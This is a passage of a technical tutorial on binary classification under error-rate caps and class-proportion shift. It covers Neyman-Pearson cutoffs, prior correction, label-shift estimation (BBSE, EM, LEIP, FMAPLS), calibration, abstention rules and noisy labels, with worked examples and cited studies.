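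Another way to avoid the minimum sample size is to assume a shape for the distributions. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, discuss a dataset of 181 lung cancer patients, of whom 31 have mesothelioma. If mesothelioma is class 0, the order-statistic method can't guarantee a 5% cap with 95% confidence, even if all 31 cases are held out. They instead assume that both classes are normal with the same covariance matrix, and set the cutoff from upper confidence limits for the mean and variance of the class 0 scores. For a single normal measurement and 30 cases, the textbook version puts the cutoff 2.22 sample standard deviations above the sample mean. In the running example, this gives a power of about 41%, slightly more than the order-statistic method gives with 59 cases.

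However, the guarantee now depends on the assumption. Huang (2026), in *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification*, simulated a rule of this type that was meant to detect at least 90% of cancers in nine out of ten samples. When the assumption was true, the rule met this target in about eight out of ten samples. When both classes were normal but had different covariance matrices, it met the target in 52% of samples with 100 cases per class and 17% with 500. The extra data shrank the safety margin but did not correct the error from the wrong model.

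### Keeping the cap on average

A less demanding aim is a false-positive rate that averages α over repeated samples. A cutoff at rank k has an average false-positive rate of (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1), so 19 scores are enough for a 5% average if the highest is the cutoff. The false-positive rate of this cutoff exceeds 5% in 38% of samples. With 500 scores, a cutoff at rank 476 keeps almost all of the attainable power, but its false-positive rate exceeds 5% in 47% of samples.

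An agency that oversees hundreds of clinics, each with its own sample, might accept a cap on the average false alarm rate, since rates above the cap at some clinics balance rates below it at others. A single clinic that will use one cutoff for years has more reason to want the stronger guarantee, because if its one sample gives a cutoff that is too low, the excess false alarms will continue for all that time.

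Even the average error rate misses its target if the same cases both train the score and set the cutoff. Huang simulated cancer tests that combine several biomarkers, choosing the combination and the cutoff together so that the test caught exactly 95% of the cancers in the sample. With 100 patients per class and three biomarkers, the tests caught an average of 91.9% of new cancers. Adding three biomarkers that carried no information lowered this to 89.4%. The chosen combination tends to suit the cancers in the sample by chance, and this is more likely with more biomarkers. Huang estimates the resulting bias by repeatedly splitting the data in half and comparing the cutoff computed on each half with the one that fits the other half. Correcting the cutoff for this bias raised the average to 94.2% with three biomarkers and 94.0% with six.

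### When the guarantee holds and when it fails

The order-statistic guarantee depends only on the class 0 scores, so it holds under label shift. It also holds if the class 1 distribution changes, although the power may then differ.

The held-out cases must be independent draws from class 0, so 59 scans of 20 patients would not be enough. They must also be correctly labelled, since mislabelled cases distort the ranking. Future class 0 cases must come from the same distribution. If the mean of class 0 in the running example moves from 0 to 0.5, the typical cutoff from 500 cases has a false-positive rate of about 9%. The cutoff from 5,000 cases has a higher rate, about 11.5%, because its margin is smaller.

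Qiu, Zhao and Zheng (2026), in *Shift-adjusted Neyman–Pearson classifiers via single index modeling (SACSIM)*, found a larger failure in data from a prostate cancer trial. Of the 743 participants, 80% were White and 13% Black. A rule built on all participants, with the false-positive rate capped at 30%, had a false-positive rate of 53% among Black participants. Black participants tended to have higher biomarker values, so more of those without high-grade cancer scored above the cutoff.

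Qiu and colleagues correct the rule using the new population's risk factors and its overall share of high-grade cancer, without individual diagnoses from that population. They give each trial participant a weight that reflects how common people with the same risk factors and outcome would be in the new population, then set the cutoff on the weighted data. This lowered the false-positive rate to 32%, but power fell from 92% to 76%. The method assumes that the risk factors combine in the same way in both populations and that only a baseline level of risk differs, which can't be tested on data without diagnoses. The theory also shows only that the false-positive rate approaches the cap as the samples grow, so unlike the order-statistic method, this one has no finite-sample guarantee.

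### Borrowing data from a related population

A clinic or weather station with few labelled cases of its own (the target) may have access to many from a similar place (the source). Kalan, Neugut and colleagues (2025), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification Under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift*, allow both class distributions to differ between source and target, whereas earlier theory allowed only class 1 to differ. When class 0 also differs, a rule that meets the cap in the source may break it in the target.

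Their procedure narrows down a set of candidate rules.

1. Using target data, shortlist the rules that meet the cap on the class 0 sample, give or take an allowance for chance, and whose false-negative rate is close to the best available.
2. Using source class 0 data, find the strictest cap, no lower than α, that at least one shortlisted rule meets. Drop the rules that exceed it by more than an allowance.
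3. Among the remaining rules, look for one that is close to the best on class 1 in both the source and the target. If there is none, choose the rule with the fewest misses in the target.

In the running example, the second step helps if class 0 has a mean of 0.5 in the source. Good target cutoffs then have source false-positive rates above 5%, and the step keeps the higher cutoffs on the shortlist and drops the lower ones, which are the most likely to violate the target's cap. If the source mean is −0.5, all the shortlisted cutoffs may meet a 5% cap in the source, in which case the step drops nothing.

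The theorem holds whether or not the source resembles the target. It requires the set of candidate rules to be convex (a weighted average of two candidates is also a candidate) and not too complex. It also replaces each error rate with a convex loss that is at least as large. With high probability, the chosen rule's loss on class 1 is then at most a constant times what target data alone would guarantee, and lower if the source is informative. Its loss on class 0 is at most α plus a slack term proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of target class 0 cases. A good source can tighten this bound.

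The theorem requires the slack to be at most seven-eighths of α. For α = 10% and 95% confidence, the constants in the paper imply that meeting this requirement takes more than 21,000 target class 0 cases. Even then, the target data alone would guarantee only that the error rate is below about 19%.

Kalan and colleagues trained neural networks to detect heavy rain at one location (the target), using 40 cases per class from there and 50 to 950 per class from another location (the source), with the false-positive rate capped at 10%. On one climate dataset, where the source was informative, the procedure kept the false-positive rate close to 10%. Training on the target alone exceeded the cap by more and missed more class 1 cases. On the other dataset, where the source was misleading, a network trained on the source alone missed many class 1 cases, but the procedure did about as well as training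 on the target alone. These results are encouraging, but the theorem doesn't explain them, because the samples were far too small and neural networks of a fixed design don't form a convex set.

Someone who needs a firm cap on the false-positive rate can use the source more simply, by training the score on source data and keeping all 40 target class 0 cases for the order-statistic method. Forty cases are enough for a 10% cap. With the cutoff at their highest score, the false-positive rate exceeds the cap only 1.5% of the time, however much the source differs from the target. This cutoff is cautious, with a typical false-positive rate of 1.7%.

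### Capping both error rates by abstaining

In the running example, no rule that classifies every case can keep both error rates below 15.9%. A rule that is allowed to abstain can achieve lower error rates on the cases it classifies. *Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal* (Ndaoud, Radchenko and Rava, 2024) studies how few cases such a rule can leave undecided while reaching a given error rate. The best rule compares the likelihood ratio with two thresholds and abstains when the ratio falls between them.

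Suppose we want both error rates to be at most 10% among the cases that get an answer. In the running example, the best rule answers class 0 below 0.60 and class 1 above 1.40. It classifies 72.5% of class 0 correctly and 8.1% wrongly, and leaves 19.4% undecided. The figures for class 1 are the same. When the classes are further apart, the rule can lower its error rates while leaving far fewer cases undecided. With means four standard deviations apart, leaving about 4% of cases undecided reduces the error rate from 2.3% to 1%.

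These figures assume known distributions. Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, set the two cutoffs from data. They train a score on one sample and use a second sample, with cases from both classes, to test every possible pair of cutoffs. For each pair and each class, they count the e wrong and k right answers and calculate

B = (1/α) ∫ (r/α)^e ((1 − r)/(1 − α))^k dr, with r running from 0 to α.

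B compares how well error rates below the cap explain the counts with how well a rate exactly at the cap does. A pair passes if B exceeds a critical value in both classes. The final rule takes the highest lower cutoff and the lowest upper cutoff among the passing pairs, so it answers every case that any of them would answer. (If the two cross, it uses the upper cutoff alone and answers everything.)

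Testing thousands of pairs would normally give many chances for a bad one to pass by luck. Rava and Gang prove that, within each class, a single random process bounds the test statistics of all the pairs that break the cap. They calculate the exact probability that this process ever exceeds the critical value, and choose the critical value to keep that probability small. Both caps then hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the quality of the score.

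The guarantee also holds under label shift, so the same two cutoffs keep both error rates within their caps for every mix of classes. The share of undecided cases can still change with the mix, because the rule may abstain more often in one class than in the other.

The procedure leaves many cases undecided. In simulations with the same separation as the running example, 10% caps and 500 cases per class for setting the cutoffs, it left 42.2% of cases undecided on average, compared with 19.4% for the best rule. A symmetric rule that abstains this often has error rates of about 5%, half the cap. The procedure is conservative, exceeding a cap in at most 0.5% of runs at every separation shown, although the tolerance was 5%. Ndaoud and colleagues' method, like the cutoff that five of 100 scores exceed, requires the caps to hold only on the sample. It left fewer cases undecided but exceeded at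 least one cap in 50% to 77% of runs.

Someone still has to deal with the undecided cases. A doctor who can order a better test can use it on these patients, where it is most useful. Without new evidence, forcing a decision brings back the trade-off between false positives and false negatives.

When a score separates the classes poorly, the procedure may classify few cases. Rava and Gang applied their procedure to records of 6,172 people in Florida, predicting who would reoffend within two years from age, number of prior offences and the score from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. With both error rates capped at 30%, the procedure left 35.5% of people unclassified. A 25% cap raised this to 64.0% and a 20% cap to 95.8%. With the 20% cap, the procedure classified no one in 570 of the 1,000 random splits of the data.

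## Correcting a trained classifier when class proportions change

A cap on each error rate still holds under label shift, but the posteriors that many classifiers output become wrong, because they depend on the class proportions in the training data. If class 1 is rarer in use than in training, its posteriors are too high, and a Bayes cutoff applied to them assigns too many cases to class 1. A short formula corrects the posteriors without retraining if we know the new proportions, and if we don't, we can often estimate them from unlabeled new cases.

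### Replacing the old prior

Let a be the share of class 1 in the training data and q the classifier's score for a case. If q is the right posterior for the training data, then q/(1 − q) is the likelihood ratio times a/(1 − a). Label shift leaves the likelihood ratio alone, so we can divide out the old prior odds and multiply by the new ones:

new odds = q/(1 − q) × [π/(1 − π)] / [a/(1 − a)].

This adds the same constant to every case's log odds. With more than two classes, we multiply each class's posterior by the ratio of its new prior to its old one, then divide by the total so that the posteriors add up to 1. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker described the formula as already well known in 2002, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*.

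The correction can be very large. In a case-control study, researchers often recruit equal numbers of patients and healthy people, so a is 0.5 however rare the disease is. Suppose a classifier trained on such a study gives someone a score of 0.9, and a clinic uses it where one person in 100 is ill. In the study, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, or nine patients for every healthy person. Multiplying by the clinic's prior odds of 1 to 99 gives corrected odds of 9 to 99, so the probability of illness is about 0.083.

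With two classes, the correction never changes the order of the scores, so it is equivalent to moving the cutoff. If the two kinds of error are equally bad, this clinic should answer "ill" only when the original score is above 0.99. In a logistic regression, it can get the same result by lowering the intercept by ln 99, or about 4.6, and leaving the other coefficients unchanged. The correction turns a score of 0.99 into 50% and a score of 0.999 into 91%, so an error in the third decimal place, which hardly mattered in the study, can change the clinic's answer.

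### Training for a different prior

We can also build the new prior into training. Counting each class 1 case π/a times and each class 0 case (1 − π)/(1 − a) times gives the training data the new population's class proportions. For the case-control study, these weights are 0.02 and 1.98. If a learning method doesn't accept weights, we can resample by duplicating cases of one class or deleting cases of the other. Deleting cases wastes data. *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) reports that duplicates can lead to overfitting, where a model learns accidents of the training sample.

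Unequal costs call for the same kind of adjustment. Elkan worked out how to make a learner with a fixed cutoff p on the posterior behave as if its cutoff were p*. We multiply the number of class 0 cases by

[p*/(1 − p*)] × [(1 − p)/p].

Most learners use a threshold of p = 0.5, and the formula then reduces to the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, p* is 0.1, and we keep one class 0 case in nine. To adjust for both a new prior and unequal costs, we give the two classes total weights in the ratio π c01 to (1 − π) c10.

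The documentation for mlr, a machine-learning package for R, has an example of this using the German loan data, where 300 of 1,000 applicants defaulted and the published costs are 5 for granting a bad loan and 1 for refusing a good one. A logistic regression with the usual cutoff of 0.5 had an average cost of 0.86 on applicants it hadn't seen. Refusing everyone would have had an average cost of 0.70. Giving defaulters a weight of 5 reduced the cost to 0.57, and duplicating them five times reduced it to 0.55.

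Rebalancing the classes has little effect on some learners. Elkan notes that a Bayesian classifier models each class separately, so changing the class frequencies only changes its estimate of the prior. A decision tree grows by choosing the measurement whose values best separate the classes. Elkan proves that if the tree scores the mixture in each branch by the square root of p(1 − p), where p is the share of class 1 there, the class proportions don't affect the choice, because they multiply every measurement's score by the same constant. Other standard scores give similar trees. The proportions matter much more during pruning, when the program removes branches that seem not to help. If one class is rare, a common program called C4.5 often prunes the tree to a single answer. Elkan therefore prefers moving the cutoff, and for trees he recommends little or no pruning.

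In 2021, Menon and colleagues proposed logit adjustment, a version of the prior correction for neural networks. A network gives each class a raw score, or logit, and turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Logit adjustment subtracts the log of each class's training frequency from its logit. As *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) explains, this removes the training prior and leaves the posterior for equally common classes. Choosing the class with the highest such posterior minimizes the balanced error, which is the average of the error rates within each class.

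Logit adjustment can also take place during training. The program adds the log class frequencies to the logits before it calculates the loss, and leaves them out when the network is in use. *Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022* (2022) gives both this version and the one applied after training, for a collection with 6,472 photographs of the most common snake species and five of the rarest. In both versions, a factor τ sets the strength of the adjustment, and τ = 1 treats the classes as equally common. If one of two classes has a training prior of 10%, τ = 0.5 gives it an implied prior of 25%.

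When classes will be unequal in use, the LADE method adjusts the logits to the class frequencies of the test data, according to *Long-tailed Visual Recognition via Gaussian Clouded Logit Adjustment* (2023).

It is easy to correct for class proportions twice by accident. Suppose class 1 makes up a tenth of the training data. Resampling to equal numbers raises its effective prior to 50%. If we then subtract the original log frequencies, the odds rise by another factor of nine, and the effective prior becomes 90%. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) tested the combination on photographs from 100 classes, the most common of which had 100 times as many training images as the rarest. Accuracy was 45.8% with resampling, 47.2% with logit adjustment and 45.0% with both. On the rarest classes, accuracy was 18.2% with resampling, 26.1% with logit adjustment and 31.4% with both, but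 on the most common classes it was 64.3%, 62.4% and 48.7%, respectively.

Even a single correction can be the wrong size, because a network doesn't always learn the prior in its training data. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) estimates the prior the network actually learned by averaging its posteriors, then divides the posteriors by that estimate. This raised accuracy by 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points in all 12 comparisons the paper reports on two large image collections. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that the assumption of unchanged class-conditional distributions is also doubtful for the rarest classes, because a class with five training images may look quite different in new images.

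### When moving the cutoff isn't enough

Retraining and moving the cutoff give the same rule if the model can represent the true posterior and has enough data to find it. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) prove in *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* that one fit by maximum likelihood, the usual method, is then enough for every prior and cost ratio. The fitted posterior approaches the true one as the sample grows, so only the cutoff has to change.

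The two approaches can disagree if the model is too simple. Dmochowski and colleagues give an example with two measurements. Class 1 has means of 0.5 and 0 and variances of 1 and 0.5, and class 0 has the same figures in the opposite order. The Bayes boundary is curved for most priors, but suppose we only allow straight lines. When the classes are equally common, the best line is the diagonal where the two measurements are equal. Moving the cutoff shifts this line without turning it. But class 1 varies more in the first measurement, so when class 1 is rare, the best evidence for it is a very high first measurement, and the best line is nearly vertical. When class 0 is rare, the best line is nearly horizontal.

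The difference can remove nearly all of the classifier's value. If class 1 makes up a tenth of cases and both kinds of error count equally, always answering class 0 gives 1,000 errors per 10,000 cases. The diagonal line, shifted to its best position, gives 998. A vertical line through 1.86, which ignores the second measurement, gives about 952. A model fitted to equal classes picks the line that works best for equal classes, and changing the cutoff shifts that line without changing its direction.

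Dmochowski and colleagues recommend weighted maximum likelihood for such cases, which weights each training case by the cost of misclassifying it. They tested it on 1,000 past loan applicants at a German bank, where the amount at stake varied by loan. A standard fit with a moved cutoff earned 3.0 Deutschmarks per applicant, and the weighted fit earned 19.8. The standard errors were 18.1 and 14.7, so the size of the gain is very uncertain, although the gain was significant at the 1% level in a paired test across applicants.

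Weighting can let a few cases with large weights dominate the fit. One dataset that Dmochowski and colleagues used, of brain recordings, had 41,438 cases but only 830 in the rarer class, and they argue that the smaller number is the better guide to how complex a model the data can support. On two small medical datasets, weighting had little advantage over moving the cutoff.

Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, note that class weights lose their effect on deep neural networks as training continues. Once a network fits every training case almost perfectly, it has little error left to trade between the classes, whatever the weights. For such networks, correcting the output is usually more dependable than weighting.

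### Estimating the new prior from the share of positive answers

Under label shift, a fixed rule keeps its power and its false-positive rate, but the share of cases it calls positive changes with π:

share called positive = π × power + (1 − π) × false-positive rate.

We can observe this share without knowing anyone's true class. Solving for π gives

π = (share called positive − false-positive rate) / (power − false-positive rate).

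The two rates come from labelled cases, preferably ones not used in training. In the running example, a rule with a cutoff of 1 classifies 22.7% of cases as positive when only 10% belong to class 1, and the formula corrects the 22.7% to 10%.

Simply counting positive predictions can also underestimate the share of patients who are ill. The classifier in the pneumonia clinic calls 5% of January's patients positive. If it detects half of the pneumonia cases and raises a false alarm for one healthy patient in 2,000, the true share with pneumonia is 9.9%. Lipton and colleagues suspected that the count would be too low, since a classifier trained when the disease was rare will tend to miss it when it is common.

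The formula gives imprecise estimates when its denominator, the power minus the false-positive rate, is small. With 1,000 unlabelled cases and a true prior of 10%, the rule with a cutoff of 1 gives an estimate of the prior with a standard error of 1.9 percentage points, even if we know the rule's error rates exactly. A poor rule with a power of 55% and a false-positive rate of 45% gives a standard error of 16 points. If the two rates are equal, the share of positive answers is the same at every prior, and the formula divides by zero.

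Errors in the two rates also distort the estimated prior, especially for a rare class. Suppose π is 1% and the cutoff is 2.10, so the rule classifies 2.2% of cases as positive. If the false-positive rate is 1.8% but someone thinks it is 2.8%, they will estimate the prior as −1.3%.

With more than two classes, the formula becomes a set of linear equations, one for each possible answer. Their coefficients form the confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier gives each answer to cases of each class. Epidemiologists were using the two-class version by the 1960s. In 2018, Lipton and colleagues developed the idea for modern classifiers under the name black box shift estimation, or BBSE. It solves the equations for the ratio of each class's new prior to its old one, which can then serve as a weight for retraining. The method has three conditions:

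- The class-conditional distributions haven't changed.
- The training data contain every class that occurs in the new data.
- The confusion matrix is invertible, so no class's pattern of answers is a mixture of the other classes' patterns. For two classes, this means that the power and the false-positive rate must differ.

The classifier doesn't have to be accurate, and its scores don't have to be good probabilities. Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimates approach the true ratios as both samples grow, and bound the squared error by a constant times

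(1/σ²) × (‖w‖² ln n / n + k ln m / m).

Here n is the number of labelled cases, m the number of unlabelled cases, k the number of classes, and ‖w‖ the norm of the vector of true ratios, which is large when the proportions have changed a lot. The number σ measures how far the confusion matrix is from being uninvertible. Each entry in this matrix is a share of all cases, not of the cases in one class, so σ is small if the classifier is poor or if some class was rare in training. Even for a perfect classifier, σ is only as large as the rarest class's share of the training cases.

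Under the same conditions, the class proportions have changed if and only if the distribution of the classifier's answers has changed. A clinic can therefore test for label shift by comparing the classifier's answers from this month with those on labelled data, instead of comparing thousands of pixels.

### The EM procedure

Counting positive answers gives a score of 0.51 the same weight as a score of 0.99. Saerens and colleagues instead used the full scores, in a procedure that is still a standard benchmark. It applies the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, a general way of finding the most likely values when some data are missing. Here the missing data are the true classes of the new cases.

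1. Start with the training prior a as the estimate of π.
2. Correct every new case's score from a to the current estimate, with the formula for a known prior.
3. Take the average of the corrected scores as the next estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

For the test with low, middle and high results, training on equally common classes gives scores of 0.25, 0.83 and 0.94. If class 1 makes up 10% of a large new population, 84% of results are low, 11.2% middle and 4.8% high. The average score is then 34.8%, which becomes the next estimate of the prior. Correcting the scores to that prior lowers their average to 25.1%, and the following rounds give 19.5% and 16.2%. The estimates converge to 10% because scores corrected to the true prior average out to that prior.

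Each round makes the new data more probable under the estimated prior. While the scores stay fixed, the log-likelihood is a sum of logarithms of linear functions of the priors. This sum is concave, so any local maximum, a value higher than its neighbours, is also the highest value overall. Saerens and colleagues warned that the procedure might stop at a lower local maximum, but that can't happen with fixed scores.

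The EM estimate uses the full scores, so it is more precise than a count of cases above a cutoff. With 1,000 unlabelled cases in the running example at π = 0.1, its standard error is about 1.5 percentage points if the scores are exact, compared with 1.9 for the count with a cutoff of 1. To match that precision with labelled cases would take about 410 for EM and 240 for the count. A typical error of 1.5 points would add only about 0.0003 to an expected cost of 0.070.

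In their main experiment, Saerens and colleagues used Ringnorm, an artificial dataset with 20 measurements per case and two normally distributed classes. They trained a small neural network on 500 cases of each class and applied it to sets of 1,000 cases with different class proportions. They repeated the whole procedure ten times. The table shows some of the average results.

| True prior | EM estimate | Confusion-matrix estimate | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy after EM | Accuracy with the true prior |
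|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% | 90.1% | 93.6% | 94.0% |
| 20% | 21.4% | 24.2% | 90.3% | 91.9% | 92.2% |
| 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% | 87.0% | 86.9% | 87.0% |
| 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% | 88.5% | 91.6% | 92.0% |

With the rare class at 10% of cases, always choosing the common class would have been right 90% of the time, so the uncorrected network was almost no better than a constant answer. The EM correction recovered most of the possible gain in accuracy, even though its estimate of the rare class's proportion was nearly five percentage points too high.

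The comparison is unfair to the confusion-matrix method, because Saerens and colleagues estimated the matrix on the same cases they used to train the network. The accuracies in the table imply that the network classified roughly 18% of cases as positive at a prior of 10%, and roughly 80% at a prior of 90%. The confusion-matrix estimates are almost the same as these percentages. Presumably the network made very few mistakes on its training cases, so the method corrected very little.

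Saerens and colleagues also give a test for whether the prior has changed. It compares the likelihood of the new data under the old and the estimated priors. In all ten repetitions, the test detected a change at each of the eight altered priors and none at 50%. They recommend correcting the scores only when the test detects a change, since an unnecessary correction slightly lowered accuracy.

They then trained networks on 50 cases of each class from three medical datasets, and tested them on data in which 20% of cases belonged to the rarer class. EM raised accuracy from 67.4% to 76.3% for diabetes, from 68.0% to 75.7% for liver disorders and from 91.3% to 92.0% for breast cancer. Always choosing the common class would have been right 80% of the time, and a classifier with correct posteriors would do at least as well. The networks for diabetes and liver disorders fell short of 80% even with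 the true prior, because correcting the prior can't repair a model that has learned the classes badly.

### What calibration adds

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that, for example, 80% of cases with a score of 0.8 belong to class 1. Modern neural networks are often overconfident, with too many scores close to 0 or 1.

The EM procedure estimates the prior wrongly when the classifier's scores are overconfident. If a network scores every case as exactly 0 or 1, multiplying the odds by a constant can't change the scores, so EM stops after one round and returns the share of positive answers. In the running example, with a cutoff of 1 and a true prior of 10%, that share is 22.7%. Milder overconfidence moves the estimate part of the way towards this figure. The confusion-matrix method doesn't have this weakness, because it measures the error rates instead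 of relying on the scores.

With two classes, EM needs only calibrated scores, provided they aren't all the same, although Zhang and colleagues state that the scores must equal the true posteriors. Calibration is enough because we can treat the score as the observation. Label shift in the original measurements is also label shift in the score, and a calibrated score is by definition the correct posterior given that score. A classifier that uses only a patient's age can therefore estimate the prior correctly from a large enough sample, as long as its scores are calibrated. With more classes, the whole list of probabilities has to be calibrated together, not just the highest one.

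Practitioners usually calibrate a network after training, on a separate set of labelled cases. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number, which reduces overconfidence but can't correct a consistent bias towards one class. Adding a constant to each class's logit can correct that bias, and for two classes, correcting a wrong prior means adding exactly this kind of constant. Bias-corrected temperature scaling includes these constants. Vector scaling includes them too, and replaces the single divisor with a separate multiplier for each class.

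### Estimators from 2025 and 2026

Zhang and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, to measure how much calibration matters. They trained a network, then drew 50 test sets with random class proportions at each of several levels of shift. The table gives the average squared error of the estimated ratios of new to old priors, in thousandths, for the most extreme shifts, with 2,500 labelled cases for calibration. RLLS is a stabilised version of BBSE, and LEIP is Zhang and colleagues' own method.

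| Calibration | RLLS | EM | LEIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 14.1 | 12.6 |
| Temperature scaling | 5.0 | 9.5 | 7.6 |
| Bias-corrected temperature scaling | 4.7 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| Vector scaling | 4.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Simply counting the network's answers gave an error of 50.1. Without good calibration, the confusion-matrix method was the best of the three. Vector scaling reduced EM's error by a factor of about 16 and RLLS's by less than a quarter. The choice of calibration mattered far more than the choice between EM and LEIP.

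LEIP (label shift estimation with incremental prior update) first accepts the network's predictions for the cases with the most confident scores and uses their class proportions as an initial estimate of the prior. It then goes through the remaining cases from most to least confident, correcting each prediction for the current estimate and updating the estimate with the resulting class. Finally, it corrects the predictions for all the cases using the latest estimate and counts the predicted classes again.

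Because LEIP counts answers instead of averaging probabilities, it should only work well when the classes hardly overlap. In the running example at π = 0.1, the Bayes rule classifies 6.2% of cases as positive. Even if LEIP's tally were exactly 10% before the last step, that step would return 6.2%, whereas EM would stay at 10%. Zhang and colleagues do assume an accurate classifier, and both of their datasets are easy for modern networks. On the other dataset, MNIST (handwritten digits), LEIP did better than EM after calibration with constants for each class but usually did worse after plain temperature scaling.

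They also found that better estimates didn't reliably improve classification. Correcting the posteriors raised accuracy slightly under the most extreme shifts and made no significant difference under milder ones. Average recall, the mean of the classes' detection rates, fell markedly under the extreme shifts. Zhang and colleagues conclude that existing ways of adapting classifiers aren't consistently effective.

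The fall in recall is expected, since the Bayes rule detects a smaller share of a class as that class becomes rarer. Someone who wants high average recall should correct towards equal class proportions, whatever the new proportions are. The small gains in accuracy are also expected, since a new prior can change few answers from a network that gives one class a probability near 1 for almost every image.

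Estimation is harder with more classes, because some have so few new cases that their estimated shares are mostly noise. An earlier method, MAPLS, steadies these estimates by adding the same number of imaginary cases to every class before each EM update. Hu and Barria's method, FMAPLS, lets the number differ between classes and adjusts it in every round. Their 2025 paper, *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, worked with two image collections, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, in which some training classes were many times rarer than others.

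The error in the estimated proportions was measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average log of the ratio of true to estimated class shares. It is zero for a perfect estimate. The table shows results for ImageNet when the most common class in the test data was about 50 times as common as the rarest.

| Method | Divergence | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|
| EM | 1.58 | 46.0% |
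| RLLS | 0.97 | 45.8% |
| BBSE | 0.35 | 50.9% |
| MAPLS | 0.23 | 51.2% |
| FMAPLS | 0.18 | 52.8% |
| FMAPLS, one case at a time | 0.22 | 52.2% |

The ranking of the older methods depends on the data. On CIFAR-100 with very uneven training classes, EM had a divergence of 0.34 and an accuracy of 52.9%, while BBSE had 2.26 and 45.1%. BBSE's results also varied widely between sets of test proportions, as we would expect from a confusion matrix with very rare classes. With less uneven training classes, FMAPLS had about half the divergence of EM (0.053 against 0.109), but its accuracy was 68.3%, against 68.5% for EM. Once an estimate is roughly right, improving it changes few predictions. We can't rank FMAPLS against LEIP from these results, because the two papers use different datasets and measures of error.

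The last row of the ImageNet table is an online version, for devices that see one case at a time and can't store them all. A simple online estimator for two classes keeps a running estimate e of the prior. It corrects each new score to e, calls the result q′, and updates

new e = e + h(q′ − e),

where h is a small step size. This is the same kind of running average that described people's shifting cutoffs in Norton and colleagues' experiment, except that people there learned the true class and this estimator has only a probability.

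The step size sets a trade-off between speed and accuracy. In the running example at π = 0.1, an estimate with a step of 0.01 follows most of a small change in the prior within about 240 cases, but fluctuates by about 2 percentage points. A step of 0.001 reduces the fluctuation to about 0.7 points but takes ten times as long. Hu and Barria prove that their online method has a similar trade-off, which the user controls with one setting. In their CIFAR-100 tests, its estimates levelled off after 1,500 to 2,000 cases. A clinic with 20 patients a day would need about three months to collect that many, but it could use far fewer with two classes instead of 100.

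Other researchers skip the separate classifier and train a network to predict the class proportions of a whole set of cases. *Class-Conditioned Gaussian Mixture Modeling for Imbalanced Time Series Quantification* (2026) describes two such systems. QuaNet processes a set of texts one after another and estimates what share is positive in tone. Deep Quantification Networks learn by directly reducing the relative error in the predicted shares. These systems suit someone who only wants to know how common a disease is, but a doctor deciding about individual patients still needs a posterior for each one, corrected to the proportions the network predicts.

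## Training samples in which the classes are mixed

Corrections for label shift assume that the training labels are right, but sometimes nobody can collect correctly labelled samples. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2013) describes a detector that helps inspectors identify nuclear material by telling neutrons from gamma rays. The fission that emits neutrons also emits gamma rays, so around half of a supposed neutron sample may be gamma rays. Pure gamma-ray sources exist, but a few background neutrons get into their measurements.

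### The likelihood ratio of two mixtures

Let u be the share of class 1 in the sample labelled class 0, and v the share of class 1 in the sample labelled class 1. With perfect labels, u = 0 and v = 1. Suppose also that the misplaced cases are typical of their class, so that a class 1 case in the wrong sample still follows p1. The two samples then have the densities

f0 = (1 − u) p0 + u p1

f1 = (1 − v) p0 + v p1.

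Dividing both by p0 and writing L for the true likelihood ratio p1/p0 gives

f1 / f0 = (1 − v + vL) / (1 − u + uL).

The derivative of the right side with respect to L is (v − u) / (1 − u + uL)², which is positive whenever u is less than v. The observed ratio therefore puts all observations in the same order as the true one, and the rule L > k is the same as

f1 / f0 > (1 − v + vk) / (1 − u + uk).

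So the mixed samples give the same family of optimal rules, and the same error trade-off curve, as clean ones. The order is right even when most of the labels in one sample are wrong, as when class 1 makes up 10% of one sample and 30% of the other. If the shares are equal, the samples have the same distribution and there is nothing to learn from comparing them. If u is greater than v, the order reverses.

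Blanchard and colleagues prove this result for likelihood ratios. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) proves the equivalent for posteriors.

### How far the cutoff moves

Suppose someone sets the cutoff in the running example so that 5% of the supposed class 0 sample lies above it, but some of that sample is really class 1.

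| Share of class 1 in the class 0 sample | Cutoff | True false-positive rate | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.645 | 5% | 64% |
| 5% | 1.95 | 2.5% | 52% |
| 10% | 2.27 | 1.2% | 39% |
| 15% | 2.52 | 0.6% | 30% |

With 5% contamination, about half of the cases above the cutoff are mislabeled class 1 cases. The rule detects them correctly, but they count as false alarms, so the cutoff ends up too high. This kind of mixing always makes the rule conservative if its power exceeds its false-positive rate. The example in the last row comes from *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (Yao, Rava and colleagues, 2021).

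Mixing also puts the Bayes threshold in the wrong place. If π = 0.1 and the two errors are weighted equally, the threshold is 9. If 5% of the class 0 sample is really class 1 and the class 1 sample is pure, an observed ratio of 9 corresponds to a true ratio of 15.5. Someone who ignores the contamination acts as if the prior were 6%. The observed ratio can't exceed 20 here, so if π were below about 4.8%, they would never choose class 1.

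### When the cap fails

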